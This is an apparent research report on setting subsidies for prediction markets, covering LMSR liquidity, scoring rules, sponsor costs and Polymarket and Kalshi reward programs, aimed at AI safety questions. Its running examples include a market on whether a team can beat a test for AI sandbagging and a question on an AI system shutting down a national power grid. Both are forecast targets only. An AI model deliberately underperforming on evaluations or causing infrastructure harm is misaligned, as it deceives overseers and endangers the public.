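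*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2017) makes this trade-off precise by dividing the error in a market price into three parts. One part, sampling error, arises because traders have only noisy estimates of the truth. Under fairly mild assumptions, it shrinks with the square root of the number of traders, whatever b is.

The market-maker bias arises because cautious traders stop buying before the price reaches what they believe. For small b, the bias grows in proportion to b. In the model, the price in an LMSR opened at 50% settles at a weighted average of the opening price and the traders' beliefs, taken in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The opening price has weight b, and each trader's belief has a weight that reflects how much cash they would risk. The last column of the table assumes one trader with a weight of $100. With ten such traders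 and b = $100, the price would settle at 77.9% instead of 66.7%.

The convergence error is the distance between the current price and the price at which trading would eventually settle. It shrinks with each trade, but more slowly if b is small. With a small b, a trader can move the price most of the way to their own belief by buying a few contracts, and the next trader can move it back just as easily. The price keeps swinging until people have built up larger positions.

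Dudík and colleagues simulated ten traders betting on a question with five outcomes. A larger b gave a smaller total error when the market ran only briefly, but a smaller b did better as the number of trades rose towards 1,000. They also found that a sponsor should set b in proportion to the cash traders are willing to spend to keep the bias constant.

An obscure research question is likely to attract few trades, which favors a large b, and little cash, which favors a small one. The simulations don't help in choosing b here, because even the shortest run had 100 trades and the sandbagging question might get five. It probably makes sense to ask a few likely traders how much they would put up, and to check that this amount would move the price most of the way to an estimate they might hold. A sponsor can also give invited traders money to trade with. The AI traders in *Information Aggregation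 with AI Agents* each started with £1,000.

Some newer designs change the liquidity as trading goes on. *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blends several market makers with different liquidity and adjusts the mixture after every trade. In simulations, the program offered more liquidity during sustained trading and less as its possible losses built up, and the total loss still had a fixed limit. But it learns from trades, so a question with only five trades would give it little data.

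### Where to put the liquidity

Other market makers also limit the sponsor's loss, but Chen and Pennock proved that none with the same worst-case loss as the LMSR is harder to move at every price, at least among makers that treat all outcomes alike and open at equal prices. When a market maker sells a contract at price p and the outcome happens, it loses 1 − p. The worst-case loss is the sum of these amounts as the price climbs to 1. A maker whose price rose more slowly everywhere would sell more contracts on the way up, so it would lose more. With a fixed budget, a sponsor can therefore add liquidity in one price range only by reducing it in another.

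They also calculated the least a sponsor must risk to guarantee a given level of liquidity. To ensure that moving the price of a yes/no question by one cent always takes at least four contracts, the sponsor must risk at least $50. An LMSR with b = $100 risks $69.31. It just meets this standard at a price of 50% and exceeds it at other prices. The $50 design raises the price in a straight line, so the price reaches 100% after someone buys only 200 contracts, which is a bad feature in a forecast. The LMSR's risk is not far above the minimum, and its price never reaches 0% or 100%.

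Manifold, the play-money site, uses a constant-product market maker instead. The sponsor puts money into a pool of Yes and No contracts and can never lose more than that amount. When a trader bets a dollar on Yes, the program turns it into one Yes and one No contract, adds the No to the pool, and gives the trader enough Yes from the pool to keep the product of the two quantities constant. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (Shabashev, 2025) describes a pool that starts with 100 contracts of each kind and ends up with 10 Yes and 1,000 No, at a Yes price of about 99%. If the answer is then yes, the pool is worth $10 and the sponsor has lost 90% of the money.

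The two designs can be compared by giving each a worst-case loss of $69.31 and opening both at 50%:

| | LMSR | Constant product |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts needed to move the price from 50% to 80% | 138.6 | 104.0 |
| Expected profit from that move if 80% is right | $19.27 | $13.86 |
| Contracts needed to move the price from 95% to 99% | 165.1 | 396.5 |
| Expected profit from that move if 99% is right | $2.47 | $4.97 |

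The LMSR puts more of the reward into moderate prices and the constant-product maker puts more of it near certainty.

Shabashev thinks the LMSR is less suitable for consumer sites, because a single value of b won't fit every question users write and because extreme opinions are expensive to express. With b = $100, moving the price from 80% to 99% means risking $299.57 to win $21.31. These objections are reasonable for a site with thousands of markets but matter less to a sponsor choosing b for one question, and Shabashev agrees that the LMSR is valuable for curated markets. The LMSR seems the better choice for a question that opens at 30% or 50% and where research could change the price a lot.

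A sponsor using a constant-product pool should also check how the pool sets its opening price. In the basic version, opening a market at 33% with a $100 subsidy puts only 50 of the 100 No contracts into the pool and leaves the sponsor holding the other 50 as a bet on No. Manifold puts the whole subsidy into the pool by holding x^p y^(1−p) constant instead of xy, where x and y are the quantities of Yes and No contracts in the pool and p is the opening probability.

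### When the sponsor pays

The sponsor can lose at most b ln n in total, but the timing of the trades also matters. Suppose nobody studies the sandbagging question, and in November 2027 a team announces that it has beaten the test. The first reader to reach the market can move the price from 50% to 99% and make $68.31. If the company had to decide about its review in March, the sponsor has spent nearly the whole subsidy on information that came too late.

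*Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) describes what it calls a uniform market maker. Its pool loses money to traders who know that its price is out of date, but the rate of loss is the same fraction of the pool's value at every price. The formula needed to achieve this depends on how the true probability tends to move. The constant-product maker is uniform if evidence arrives as many small independent clues, while a question that depends on whether a running score ends above zero needs a different formula.

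A sponsor with a uniform maker can control when it expects to lose money by withdrawing liquidity on a schedule. In an example based on the running score, the sponsor is willing to lose a quarter of its money on average. To lose it at a steady rate, the sponsor starts with half the money in the pool and keeps liquidity proportional to the square root of the time left. If it instead starts with all the money in the pool and cuts liquidity to less than a third of its starting level by the halfway point, it expects to take two thirds of the loss in the first half.

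The second schedule would suit the company with a March deadline, though for a single question the sponsor could get most of the benefit by closing the market in March. The theory also assumes that the probability moves gradually, whereas the sandbagging estimate would probably jump when somebody published a result. Moallemi and colleagues note that a designer might prefer to concentrate the subsidy at prices where decisions are most sensitive, rather than spread it evenly. For the company, this would be around its 25% threshold.

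### Rare events

Any of these designs has trouble with questions that open at around 2%, as questions about disasters may. If a sponsor will risk at most $100 on such a question, b can be no more than about $25.56. A researcher who discovers that the true chance is 5%, two and a half times the opening estimate, can then expect to earn 42 cents by trading.

Order books also work poorly at these prices. Someone who sells a contract at 5 cents has to lock up the other 95 cents until the question resolves. Li, Chaliasos and Xu (2026), in *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets*, recorded Polymarket's order books on 24 September 2026 and examined 673 markets in which one side traded between half a cent and 5 cents and at least two weeks remained. In the 159 markets with $100,000 or more on offer, the typical buyer of 10,000 contracts would pay 1.12 times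 the midpoint price. In the other 514, the typical buyer would pay 6.6 times the midpoint, and 27 of those markets could not fill the order.

Li and colleagues' remedy is to sell contracts on many rare events and back them all with one reserve, as an insurer does. Buyers' payments must cover the average payout in the worst 10% of scenarios, and the payments plus the reserve must cover the average payout in the worst 1%. The program rejects any trade that would break either rule. If the reserve still runs out, the program cuts every winner's payout by the same percentage. With 100 unrelated events that each have a 2% chance of happening, $1 of reserve can back $55.34 of contracts, compared with $1.02 if the seller had to cover every possible payout. Li and colleagues replayed the design on 907 Polymarket markets that had resolved over 30 months, and the reserve never ran out.

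A sponsor can't use this design to obtain an estimate, because it takes the probabilities as an input and doesn't learn from trades. Its prices are also well above the probabilities. For example, the first buyer of a contract on a 2% event pays 20 cents. Li and colleagues say the design is not a venue for discovering prices. It could help people who want to insure against a rare event that someone else has already priced.

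Pooling is still useful to a sponsor with many rare-event questions. Suppose it has $10,000 for 100 LMSRs that all open at 2%. To cover every worst case, it can risk only $100 on each. If the events are unrelated, it could set b ten times higher, and the money would run out only if ten or more of the 100 events happened. A researcher who corrects 2% to 5% would then expect to earn $4.16, which is better but still won't pay for much research.

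The underwriting design is riskier if the events are correlated. A correlation of just 0.01 cuts the contracts that $1 can back from $55.34 to $27.00, and a correlation of 0.1 cuts them to $6.01. If the operator assumes the events are independent but their true correlation is 0.01, the chance of the reserve running out rises from 0.4% to 3.4%. Polymarket's rare events came from sports, politics, culture and business, and showed no sign of clustering. AI disasters could easily be more correlated, because one unexpectedly capable model might cause several at once.

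## Setting the subsidy from the cost of research

A market with b = $100 pays an average of $19.27 to someone who discovers that a question priced at 50% has an 80% chance of resolving yes. Hardly anyone would train a model and run a sandbagging test on it for that. A sponsor can start from the cost of the research and calculate the b that would pay for it.

### The price of information

Call the market's question X and the result of the research Y. A trader who moves the price from r to a correct belief p earns b × KL(p‖r) on average. Before doing the research, the trader doesn't know which result will come up, so the expected profit is an average over all of them:

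b × (P(y₁) KL(p₁‖r) + P(y₂) KL(p₂‖r) + …).

P(yᵢ) is the chance of result yᵢ, and pᵢ is what the trader would believe after seeing it. If the market price already matches the trader's belief, the part in brackets is the mutual information between X and Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − P(y₁) H(X|y₁) − P(y₂) H(X|y₂) − …

H(X) is the entropy of the question now, and H(X|yᵢ) is its entropy after result yᵢ. Mutual information is therefore the average uncertainty that the research removes. Researchers use the same quantity, measured in bits, to compare questions. The LMSR uses natural logarithms, so the unit here is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

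The trader expects to earn b × I(X;Y), so b is the price that the sponsor pays for a nat of information. Research that costs c is worth doing only if

b ≥ c / I(X;Y).

Take the company that was deciding whether to buy the $500,000 review. The research it was considering would move its estimate from 20% to either 50% or 10%, which removes 0.083 nats of uncertainty on average. If that research cost $2,000, b would have to be at least $24,000. The worst-case loss would be about $38,600, well below the $125,000 that the answer is worth to the company.

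A badly chosen opening price doesn't make research more attractive. The researcher can profit from correcting the price without doing any research, and the experiment adds b × I(X;Y) to that profit, the same amount it would add if the opening price were good.

This link between information and profit depends on the automated market maker. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show that it doesn't hold on an order book, where a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In one of their examples, this happens to a forecaster who follows the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for choosing the size of a bet. They also cite a leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades, on which every AI agent lost money although several were more accurate than the market. A sponsor therefore can't use the formula for b to decide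 how much to spend on an order-book exchange like Kalshi.

### A question at even odds

Suppose a $2,000 experiment will move the estimate for the sandbagging question from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with equal chances. Either result provides 0.1927 nats of information, so b must be at least $2,000 / 0.1927, or about $10,400. At that minimum, the worst-case loss is b ln 2, or about $7,200.

If the result is 80%, the researcher spends $9,508 on Yes contracts and expects to make $2,000, just enough to cover the experiment, so a sponsor should treat $10,400 as a minimum.

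More decisive research needs a smaller subsidy. If the experiment were certain to settle the question, it would remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty, so a b of $2,885 would be enough and the worst-case loss would be only $2,000. If a researcher has already done the experiment for another reason and needs only $50 worth of time to trade on it, a b of about $260 is enough, with a worst-case loss of $180.

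### An unlikely catastrophe

Another question, whether an AI system will shut down a national power grid by the end of 2027, opens at 2%. The research again costs $2,000. It has a 1 in 5 chance of raising the estimate to 6% and a 4 in 5 chance of lowering it to 1%.

The research removes only 0.0078 nats of uncertainty on average, although it triples or halves the estimate. The sponsor therefore needs a b of about $255,000, which puts the worst-case loss, b ln(1/0.02), close to $1 million. The table shows what the researcher would have to do to collect the reward in each case.

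| Estimate after the research | Chance of this result | Researcher puts up | Profit if the trade wins | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% becomes 80% or 20% | Certain | $9,508 | $4,877 | $2,000 |
| 2% becomes 6% | 1 in 5 | $10,625 | $280,101 | $6,819 |
| 2% becomes 1% | 4 in 5 | $176,724 | $2,588 | $795 |

The research will probably find that the danger is smaller than people thought. To report this through the market, the researcher has to tie up about $177,000 for the chance to earn about $2,600, and loses the whole $177,000 if the grid goes down. Few people have that much money to spare, and those who do could earn more than the trade's expected profit within six weeks from a savings account at 4% interest.

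If the question takes a year to resolve, a researcher who could earn 4% elsewhere won't trade the price down from 2% to 1%, however large b is. The profit from finding 6% then has to cover the whole cost of the experiment, which raises the required b to about $400,000 and the worst-case loss to nearly $1.6 million. In four cases out of five, the price would stay at 2% even though the researcher knew that 1% was a better estimate.

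Less likely events need a larger subsidy, because when an event is rare, research that multiplies its probability by a given factor removes an amount of uncertainty roughly proportional to that probability. If the question opened at 0.2%, and the research would move it to 0.6% or 0.1%, b would have to be about $2.6 million and the worst-case loss would be about $16 million. The researcher would also have to trust the sponsor to pay out after a disaster.

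A government might gain a great deal from learning that the risk to its grid is 6%, but the LMSR pays for the reduction in uncertainty, regardless of what is at stake. A sponsor worried about a catastrophe should normally pay for the research another way, or run the market on an earlier event that has a moderate chance of happening and would change the estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

### What the sponsor will probably pay

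A sponsor needs to set aside enough money to cover the worst-case loss, but the average loss can be far smaller. In both examples, if the researcher is the only trader and the market closes before anyone learns the answer, the sponsor loses $2,000 on average, which equals the cost of the research.

If the market stays open until the answer is public, other traders will push the price the rest of the way to 0% or 100%. The sponsor of the 50% question then pays close to $7,200 whatever the answer is, and on average $2,000 of that goes to the researcher. The sponsor of the grid question has a 98% chance of paying about $5,200 and a 2% chance of paying about $1 million. That averages $25,000, more than nine tenths of which goes to people who trade on the public answer. Closing the market early is therefore even more important for a rare event than for a 50% one.

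### Rewards that can't leave the forecaster worse off

Many researchers won't risk thousands of dollars of their own money. A sponsor can instead offer one forecaster a payment that depends on the forecast and the outcome but never falls below zero. The payment may still not cover the cost of the research, so it has to make doing the research more attractive than guessing.

Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, give the smallest budget that achieves this in a simple case. The answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Work costs c, and it reveals the answer with probability p and otherwise teaches the forecaster nothing. The sponsor knows c and p but can't see whether the forecaster has worked, and the forecaster cares only about average earnings. The sponsor then needs a budget of 2c/p and should pay

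- 2c/p for a correct answer,
- nothing for a wrong answer,
- c/p for "don't know".

Suppose an experiment costs c and reveals the answer with probability p. A forecaster who doesn't run it earns c/p on average, either by saying "don't know" or by guessing. A forecaster who runs it earns 2c/p with probability p and c/p otherwise. That averages c/p + c, so the extra income exactly covers the cost of the experiment. If the experiment costs $2,000 and has a 50% chance of revealing the answer, the sponsor must be ready to pay $8,000 and will pay $6,000 on average. The forecaster would get $4,000 of that on average without running the experiment.

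Most research changes how likely an answer seems without settling the question. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) finds the rule that gives forecasters the strongest incentive to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. For a yes/no question, under the best rule, the forecaster says only whether the probability is above or below the shared starting estimate. The sponsor sets the payments so that an uninformed forecaster would expect to earn the same from either answer. A graph of expected earnings against belief is V-shaped, with its lowest point at the starting estimate.

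On the sandbagging question, the sponsor would pay a prize if the forecaster picked the right side of 50%. The experiment raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so a prize of $6,667 is just enough to make the experiment worth running. Under the quadratic rule, the sponsor would need to offer a maximum payment of $22,222 to create the same incentive, and would pay $16,667 to a forecaster who did no research and always answered 50%.

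For the grid question, the rule pays $245,000 if the forecaster says "above 2%" and the grid goes down, or $5,000 if the forecaster says "below 2%" and the grid stays up. The maximum payment is a quarter of the LMSR's worst-case loss, and the forecaster doesn't have to tie up any money to report "below 2%". The average payment is $6,900, but $245,000 is a lot to set aside for $2,000 of research.

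To design this rule, the sponsor needs to know the starting estimate, but not every result the research might produce. If the starting estimate is unclear, the quadratic rule is a safer choice than it looks from these figures. Li, Hartline and colleagues prove that it comes within a constant factor of the best rule a sponsor could choose without knowing that estimate.

The two-option rule also gives the forecaster no reason to distinguish between 60% and 99%. Adding a small payment under an ordinary proper scoring rule gives them a reason to report their exact probability, while the main payment motivates the work.

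The same theory applies to a forecaster who answers several questions. Suppose a $2,000 study has a 1 in 10 chance of settling each of ten even-odds questions, independently. If the sponsor pays for the average score across all ten, the study raises the forecaster's expected payment by 5% of the maximum, so the maximum has to be $40,000 to cover the cost of the study. If the sponsor instead scores one answer, which the forecaster chooses after finishing the study, a maximum of $6,142 is enough, because the study has a 65% chance of settling at least one question and the forecaster will choose one that it settled.

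Letting the forecaster choose is less effective if each question requires separate work, because the forecaster can skip most of it. For that case, Hartline and colleagues study two other rules. One adds up the scores for the questions but caps the total, and the other pays the full budget if enough answers are correct. For any set of tasks in their model, at least one of them achieves a fixed fraction of what the best possible rule would.

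### Paying for a more precise answer

We have assumed so far that the researcher does either a whole study or none of it, but researchers can often choose how much work to do. Eric Neyman, George Noarov and Matt Weinberg analysed a forecaster who predicts the toss of a biased coin and can pay for practice tosses first. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), presents the results.

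Suppose the question is whether the sandbagging test will flag the next model that an auditor trains, and a researcher can try the test on similar models for $10 each. After n trials, one more trial increases the expected reward under the logarithmic rule by about b/(2n²). The researcher therefore stops after roughly

n = √(b / 2c)

trials, where c is the cost of one. With b = $50,000, this is about 50 trials, which cost $500.

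The error in an estimate like this falls with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes 200 trials, and the sponsor has to raise b to $800,000 to get them. In general, halving the error requires a reward 16 times as large. Buying the trials directly would raise the cost only fourfold, from $500 to $2,000, so bigger rewards are a very inefficient way to get a slightly better answer.

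The cost of research also limits how accurate any market can be. *ForesightFlow* (2026) cites an argument by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz that prices can't be perfectly informative if information is costly to acquire. If the price already reflected everything a study could reveal, nobody could earn back the cost of the study.

Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg also compared scoring rules that would pay the same amount on average to a forecaster who knew the coin's exact bias. The best rule depends on how much the sponsor minds large errors. If the sponsor wants to minimize the average squared error, a rule that punishes confident mistakes more harshly than the logarithmic rule is close to the best. The logarithmic rule is close to the best for the average fourth power of the error, and the quadratic rule only if the sponsor cares almost entirely about the largest errors.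 Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, judged rules by the weakest incentive the rules give as samples accumulate, and found the logarithmic rule best for repeated coin tosses. A sponsor who already uses an LMSR seems to have little reason to switch to a more unusual rule.

For a numerical question, the sponsor can use a much simpler reward, paying the whole prize if the forecast is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) shows that if forecasting errors follow a bell curve or most other common distributions, no other payment rule with the same budget gets a more precise forecast, whatever the forecaster's costs or attitude to risk.

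The sponsor starts with the narrowest cutoff that the forecaster would accept. If errors follow a bell curve, the sponsor should widen any cutoff narrower than one standard deviation of the forecaster's error to one standard deviation, which should let a good forecaster win at least 68% of the time. Suppose the question is how many of 100 deceptive models a test will flag, and a month's work would give a forecast with a standard deviation of five. A prize for coming within two models of the answer would probably discourage the work, because the forecaster would win less than a third of the time even after a month of it.

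Wu's main result assumes that the sponsor has no other use for money left in the budget. The sponsor also gets only a single number from a prize of this kind, with no indication of how confident the forecaster is.

### Risk and limited money

After finding that the sandbagging question has an 80% chance of resolving yes, the researcher in the even-odds market still has a 1 in 5 chance of losing $9,508 on the trade, on top of the $2,000 spent on the experiment. Many people would turn this down even though they would break even on average.

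Other researchers can't afford the trade. A researcher with only $1,000 can move the price from 50% to just under 55% and expects to earn $530, which is too little to make the experiment worth doing. Even a researcher with enough money gives up the interest it could earn elsewhere. If the question takes a year to resolve and that interest is 4%, the required b rises from $10,400 to about $12,600. The sponsor can solve this last problem by paying interest on the stakes.

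With guaranteed payments, forecasters don't need capital, but they still face risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, November 2026) begins with the quadratic rule. A forecaster who believes an event is 75% likely and reports 75% will earn either $93.75 or $43.75, with an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% earns $75 whatever happens. A forecaster who dislikes risk enough will choose the certain $75, so the sponsor gets a false report.

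If the sponsor knows how risk-averse the forecaster is, Liu and Saona can adjust the payments so that the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. The rule that gives the strongest incentive to do research still has two options, which the forecaster finds equally attractive at the starting estimate. The payments depend only on that estimate and the forecaster's risk aversion, so the sponsor doesn't need to know how informative the research will be.

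Their most surprising result is that slight risk aversion can increase the amount a forecaster will pay for research. Suppose a sponsor offers an $8,000 prize for choosing the right side of 50%, and research would move the estimate to 75% or 25%. A forecaster who cares only about average earnings would pay up to $2,000 for this research. In their model, a slightly risk-averse forecaster, who values an even chance at the prize at $3,320, would pay up to $2,104 because the research also makes winning more certain. A more risk-averse forecaster, who values that chance at $1,098, would pay at most $1,088, and the amount falls towards zero as risk aversion increases further. A sponsor should therefore add a margin to the subsidy in case the forecaster is cautious.

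The sponsor usually won't know how the forecaster feels about risk. Liu and Saona prove that a payment rule that encourages honesty at every level of risk aversion in their model can reveal only whether the forecaster thinks yes is more likely than no. They note that a sponsor can still get exact probabilities by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. For example, where the quadratic rule would pay $84, the sponsor could give the forecaster an 84% chance of winning $100. The forecaster then wants the best chance of winning, which an honest report provides.

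### When more than one person could do the work

The formula for b assumes that one researcher will collect the whole reward. Suppose two researchers could each run a $2,000 experiment that would move the probability from 50% to either 80% or 20%, with independent errors. With b at about $10,400, the first to trade earns $2,000 on average, but the second earns only $1,312, because the market price already reflects some of what the second experiment shows. If neither knows who will finish first, each expects $1,656, which is less than the experiment costs, so both may decide not to run it. To make the second experiment worthwhile, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $15,800.

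The problem is worse if they plan the same experiment. The second to finish would then earn nothing, so each expects $1,000. The sponsor could avoid this by asking people to announce what they are working on, or by assigning the experiment to one of them.

Researchers may also wait before trading. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023), which uses prediction markets as an analogy for how the brain interprets images, summarizes the theory of when traders do this. Traders reveal what they know immediately if their information overlaps, because it loses value once someone else trades, but they hold back if each person's information makes the other's more valuable.

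For example, the developer may have two versions of its sandbagging test. One team knows which version it will use, and another team knows which version people can beat. Neither team can improve on a 50% estimate alone, but together they could settle the question. If either team reveals its information first, it earns nothing and the other can earn about $7,200. Both teams therefore have a reason to wait, and increasing b only increases the amount they can earn by waiting. The sponsor would do better to pay the teams to share their information with each other.

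### When a fee is cheaper

If the sponsor knows of someone who can do the $2,000 experiment, and can check that they did it, the obvious alternative is to pay them $2,000.

| | Sandbagging question (50%) | Grid question (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the research | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| LMSR: average loss if it closes before the answer is public | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| LMSR: average loss if it stays open until the answer is public | $7,192 | $24,996 |
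| LMSR: worst-case loss | $7,192 | $997,405 |
| Two-option rule: average payment | $5,333 | $6,900 |
| Two-option rule: largest payment | $6,667 | $245,000 |

The LMSR costs the same as the fee only if the market closes in time and all the trading is done by one researcher who has enough money and doesn't mind risk. The two-option rule costs more than the fee because the sponsor has to pay enough to make guessing unattractive. On the sandbagging question, the difference averages $3,333. A sponsor who can check the work for less than that should pay the fee.

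A sponsor can often check that AI safety research was done, since an experiment leaves behind code, logs and trained models. Checking is harder if the work is mainly reading and thinking. A fee alone gives the researcher no reason to report the result honestly, but adding a small scoring-rule payment can. For example, a sponsor could offer $2,000 for the experiment and up to $100 more for an accurate forecast.

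A market is more useful if the sponsor doesn't know who could do the research, or suspects somebody already has the answer. In that case it makes sense to start with a small b. If nobody trades, the sponsor has lost nothing and can look for a researcher to hire.

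## Paying for liquidity on public exchanges

A market maker is no use without traders, and Kalshi and Polymarket already have plenty. Both use order books, though, so a sponsor can't just choose a value of b and leave an LMSR running. The sponsor has to post offers near the current price or pay others to do it.

### Why traders don't leave offers standing

An LMSR keeps quoting a price whatever happens. People who post offers in an order book can change or cancel them when news arrives. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that they are trying to make a profit. The spread pays them for their risk.

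Suppose someone offers to sell Yes on the sandbagging question at 52 cents and leaves the offer open overnight. If a team then publishes a convincing demonstration that the test fails, the first person to read it buys all the contracts on offer, and the seller loses 48 cents on each. In a busy market, casual traders pay the spread often enough to cover losses like this. On an obscure question, almost anyone who accepts an offer knows something that the person who posted it doesn't, so it makes sense to post offers far from the midpoint or none at all.

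Traders collect liquidity rewards for leaving offers up, even if nobody accepts them.

### The current rules

Under Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each market has a minimum order size and a maximum distance v from the midpoint, which Polymarket adjusts to ignore very small orders. An order at distance s from the midpoint gets a score proportional to

size × ((v − s)/v)².

If v is 3 cents, a contract offered 1 cent from the midpoint scores four times as much as one offered 2 cents away. Suppose a market pays $30 a day, split between two traders. One keeps 200 contracts on each side at 1 cent from the midpoint, and the other keeps 400 on each side at 2 cents. The first earns $20 and the second earns $10, although the second has about twice as much money tied up.

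Kalshi has a similar scheme, which it describes in Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*:

| | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the order book | Once a minute, at a random moment | Once a second, at a random moment |
| Full credit for | Orders at the midpoint | Orders at or better than a reference price, which it recalculates at each check |
| Offers on one side only | Reduced score if the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, otherwise nothing | The check doesn't count, and the total payout shrinks |
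| Daily reward per market | Varies by market | $1 to $1,000 |
| Smallest payout | $1 | $1 |

Kalshi also sets a target size of between 100 and 20,000 contracts, and a check counts only if at least that many are on offer on each side. In Kalshi's example, a market with a $100 reward has enough offers in only 8,000 of 10,000 checks, so a trader with a 20% share gets $16 instead of $20. Kalshi's rule protects the payer better than Polymarket's, which divides the day's reward among whoever qualifies. On a neglected question, one Polymarket trader with the smallest permitted orders could collect the whole reward until somebody else noticed.

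A sponsor will probably have to use Polymarket. Van Haaster reports in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* that anyone can now add rewards to any Polymarket market. According to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*, the sponsor deposits a sum and sets a daily limit, so $1,000 at $100 a day lasts ten days. The sponsor gets none of the deposit back. Polymarket's separate US exchange runs its own weekly program, the *Standing Order Incentive Program*, for contracts that the exchange selects.

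Kalshi decides which of its markets get rewards, and its published rules describe no way for outsiders to add money. The rewards program excludes users outside the United States and ends on 1 January 2027 unless Kalshi extends it. Kalshi also signs up professional market makers through auctions, in which each one names the smallest reward it would accept for meeting set requirements. A sponsor would do well to copy this auction, because it shows what liquidity costs before anyone pays for it. The active list in Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* for June 2026 included markets on hourly New York weather, oil, music streams and the words Donald Trump would say, but none on AI.

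### What the rewards buy

The clearest evidence comes from an odd market, Polymarket's question on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. On 17 February 2026, somebody added about $70,000 in liquidity rewards to it. *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*, by Telonex, a company that sells trading data, compares the order book in the week before with the three days after. The amount on offer at the best prices rose 23.5-fold, and pushing the price up by a cent became 7.8 times as expensive. The order book could fill a $100,000 purchase of Yes 4.3% of the time before the rewards and all of the time afterwards. The number of traders posting offers that others accepted rose from 302 to 639.

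The rewards bought a great deal of liquidity within minutes. But nearly 14,000 accounts had traded this market, so many people were likely to notice the rewards. The spread was already as narrow as the exchange allowed and didn't change. Despite the added depth, Yes still traded at around 3 or 4 cents, which few people would accept as the real chance of the Second Coming within ten months.

Studies disagree on whether liquidity improves forecasts. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) simulated markets and improved one feature at a time. Perfecting liquidity before anything else raised the overall score by 0.37, compared with 0.09 for better information, presumably because information can't move a price if nobody can trade on it. But *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of every trade on Polymarket's first exchange, found that markets with wider spreads had smaller forecast errors. It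 attributes this to niche markets attracting specialists and few casual traders.

Neither result shows what would happen to a neglected research question if someone started paying $30 a day for offers on it. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes a way to study such programs and expects them to lower trading costs more than they improve forecasts. A sponsor should run a small trial before committing much money.

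### A plan for AI markets

An active Polymarket trader proposed on the forum LessWrong that funders use these rewards for AI questions. Polymarket then had about 25 AI markets, most of them dull and all thinly traded. It was spending $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, but only $5 a day on the market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trader wanted to raise about $55,000, enough to pay $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months.

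The trader argued that the most profitable traders don't spend time on illiquid markets, where correcting a strange price might earn them only a few dollars. The trader also thought AI questions would be cheap to support, because their probabilities seldom change much from day to day and people posting offers would rarely lose money on outdated ones. A funder could stop at any time, since the rewards go out daily. The trader disclosed that they stood to gain from the extra money and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets.

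Nobody seems to have announced funding for the plan. Polymarket had no formal way to accept outside money at the time but has since built one, so a funder could now try the plan without negotiating.

As a rough estimate, a reward of $30 a day might attract about $6,000 of offers on the sandbagging question, half on each side, if traders want to earn half a percent a day on money they leave in the order book. If the midpoint is 50 cents and the offers are 2 cents away from it, a researcher who learns that the true chance is 80% can buy 6,250 Yes contracts at 52 cents and expects to make $1,750.

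Six months of rewards would cost about $5,500, even if nobody did any research. An LMSR with a worst-case loss of $5,500 would offer the same researcher about $1,500 and cost nothing if nobody traded. The half-percent figure is a guess, and traders who expected a well-informed researcher to turn up would want more. The plan also assumes calm prices, which is a poor fit for a question that a single published result could settle.

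### Posting the offers yourself

In 2023 Ezra Brodey, a former head of markets at the site Insight Prediction, tried the other approach, using a trading bot to post offers on Polymarket. Brodey's application on the funding site Manifund asked for $8,000. The money came through a $20,000 round in which investors bought stakes in forecasting projects. The blog Astral Codex Ten described the round in *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*.

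The bot put $6,040 into six markets:

| Market | Money put in | Gain or loss (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cuts the land bridge to Crimea by November | $2,960 | −$2,942 |
| A claimed room-temperature superconductor is real | $1,210 | −$938 |
| North Korean nuclear test | $805 | −$454 |
| Military intervention in Niger | $455 | −$28 |
| Ceasefire in Ukraine by the end of the year | $305 | −$41 |
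| GPT-4 has at least 500 billion parameters | $305 | +$11 |
| Total | $6,040 | −$4,391 |

Most of the losses came from sudden price changes. When a price fell, the bot kept buying from people who had seen the news. It ended up with 5,483 superconductor contracts, which had cost an average of 21.6 cents each and were by then worth 5 cents. Brodey calculated the losses at current prices while some markets were still open, so the final total may have been different.

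Brodey attributed $76,292 of trading to the subsidy, which is $17.37 for each dollar of net loss, or $12.63 for each dollar committed. Neither ratio includes $800 for programming or Brodey's 40 hours of unpaid work. Brodey also didn't measure whether the subsidy made the prices more accurate, and accuracy is what a sponsor would be paying for.

Getting questions listed was also difficult. Polymarket wanted markets that would resolve by the end of the year, and later wanted very short-term ones that might go viral. It set up contracts on Libyan elections and an Iran nuclear deal but never published them. A market on AI regulation, which Brodey particularly wanted, didn't appear either. The only AI question in the pilot was one Polymarket had already listed. Americans couldn't legally trade on the site, so the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who lives in Spain, had to run the bot and fix every problem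 with it.

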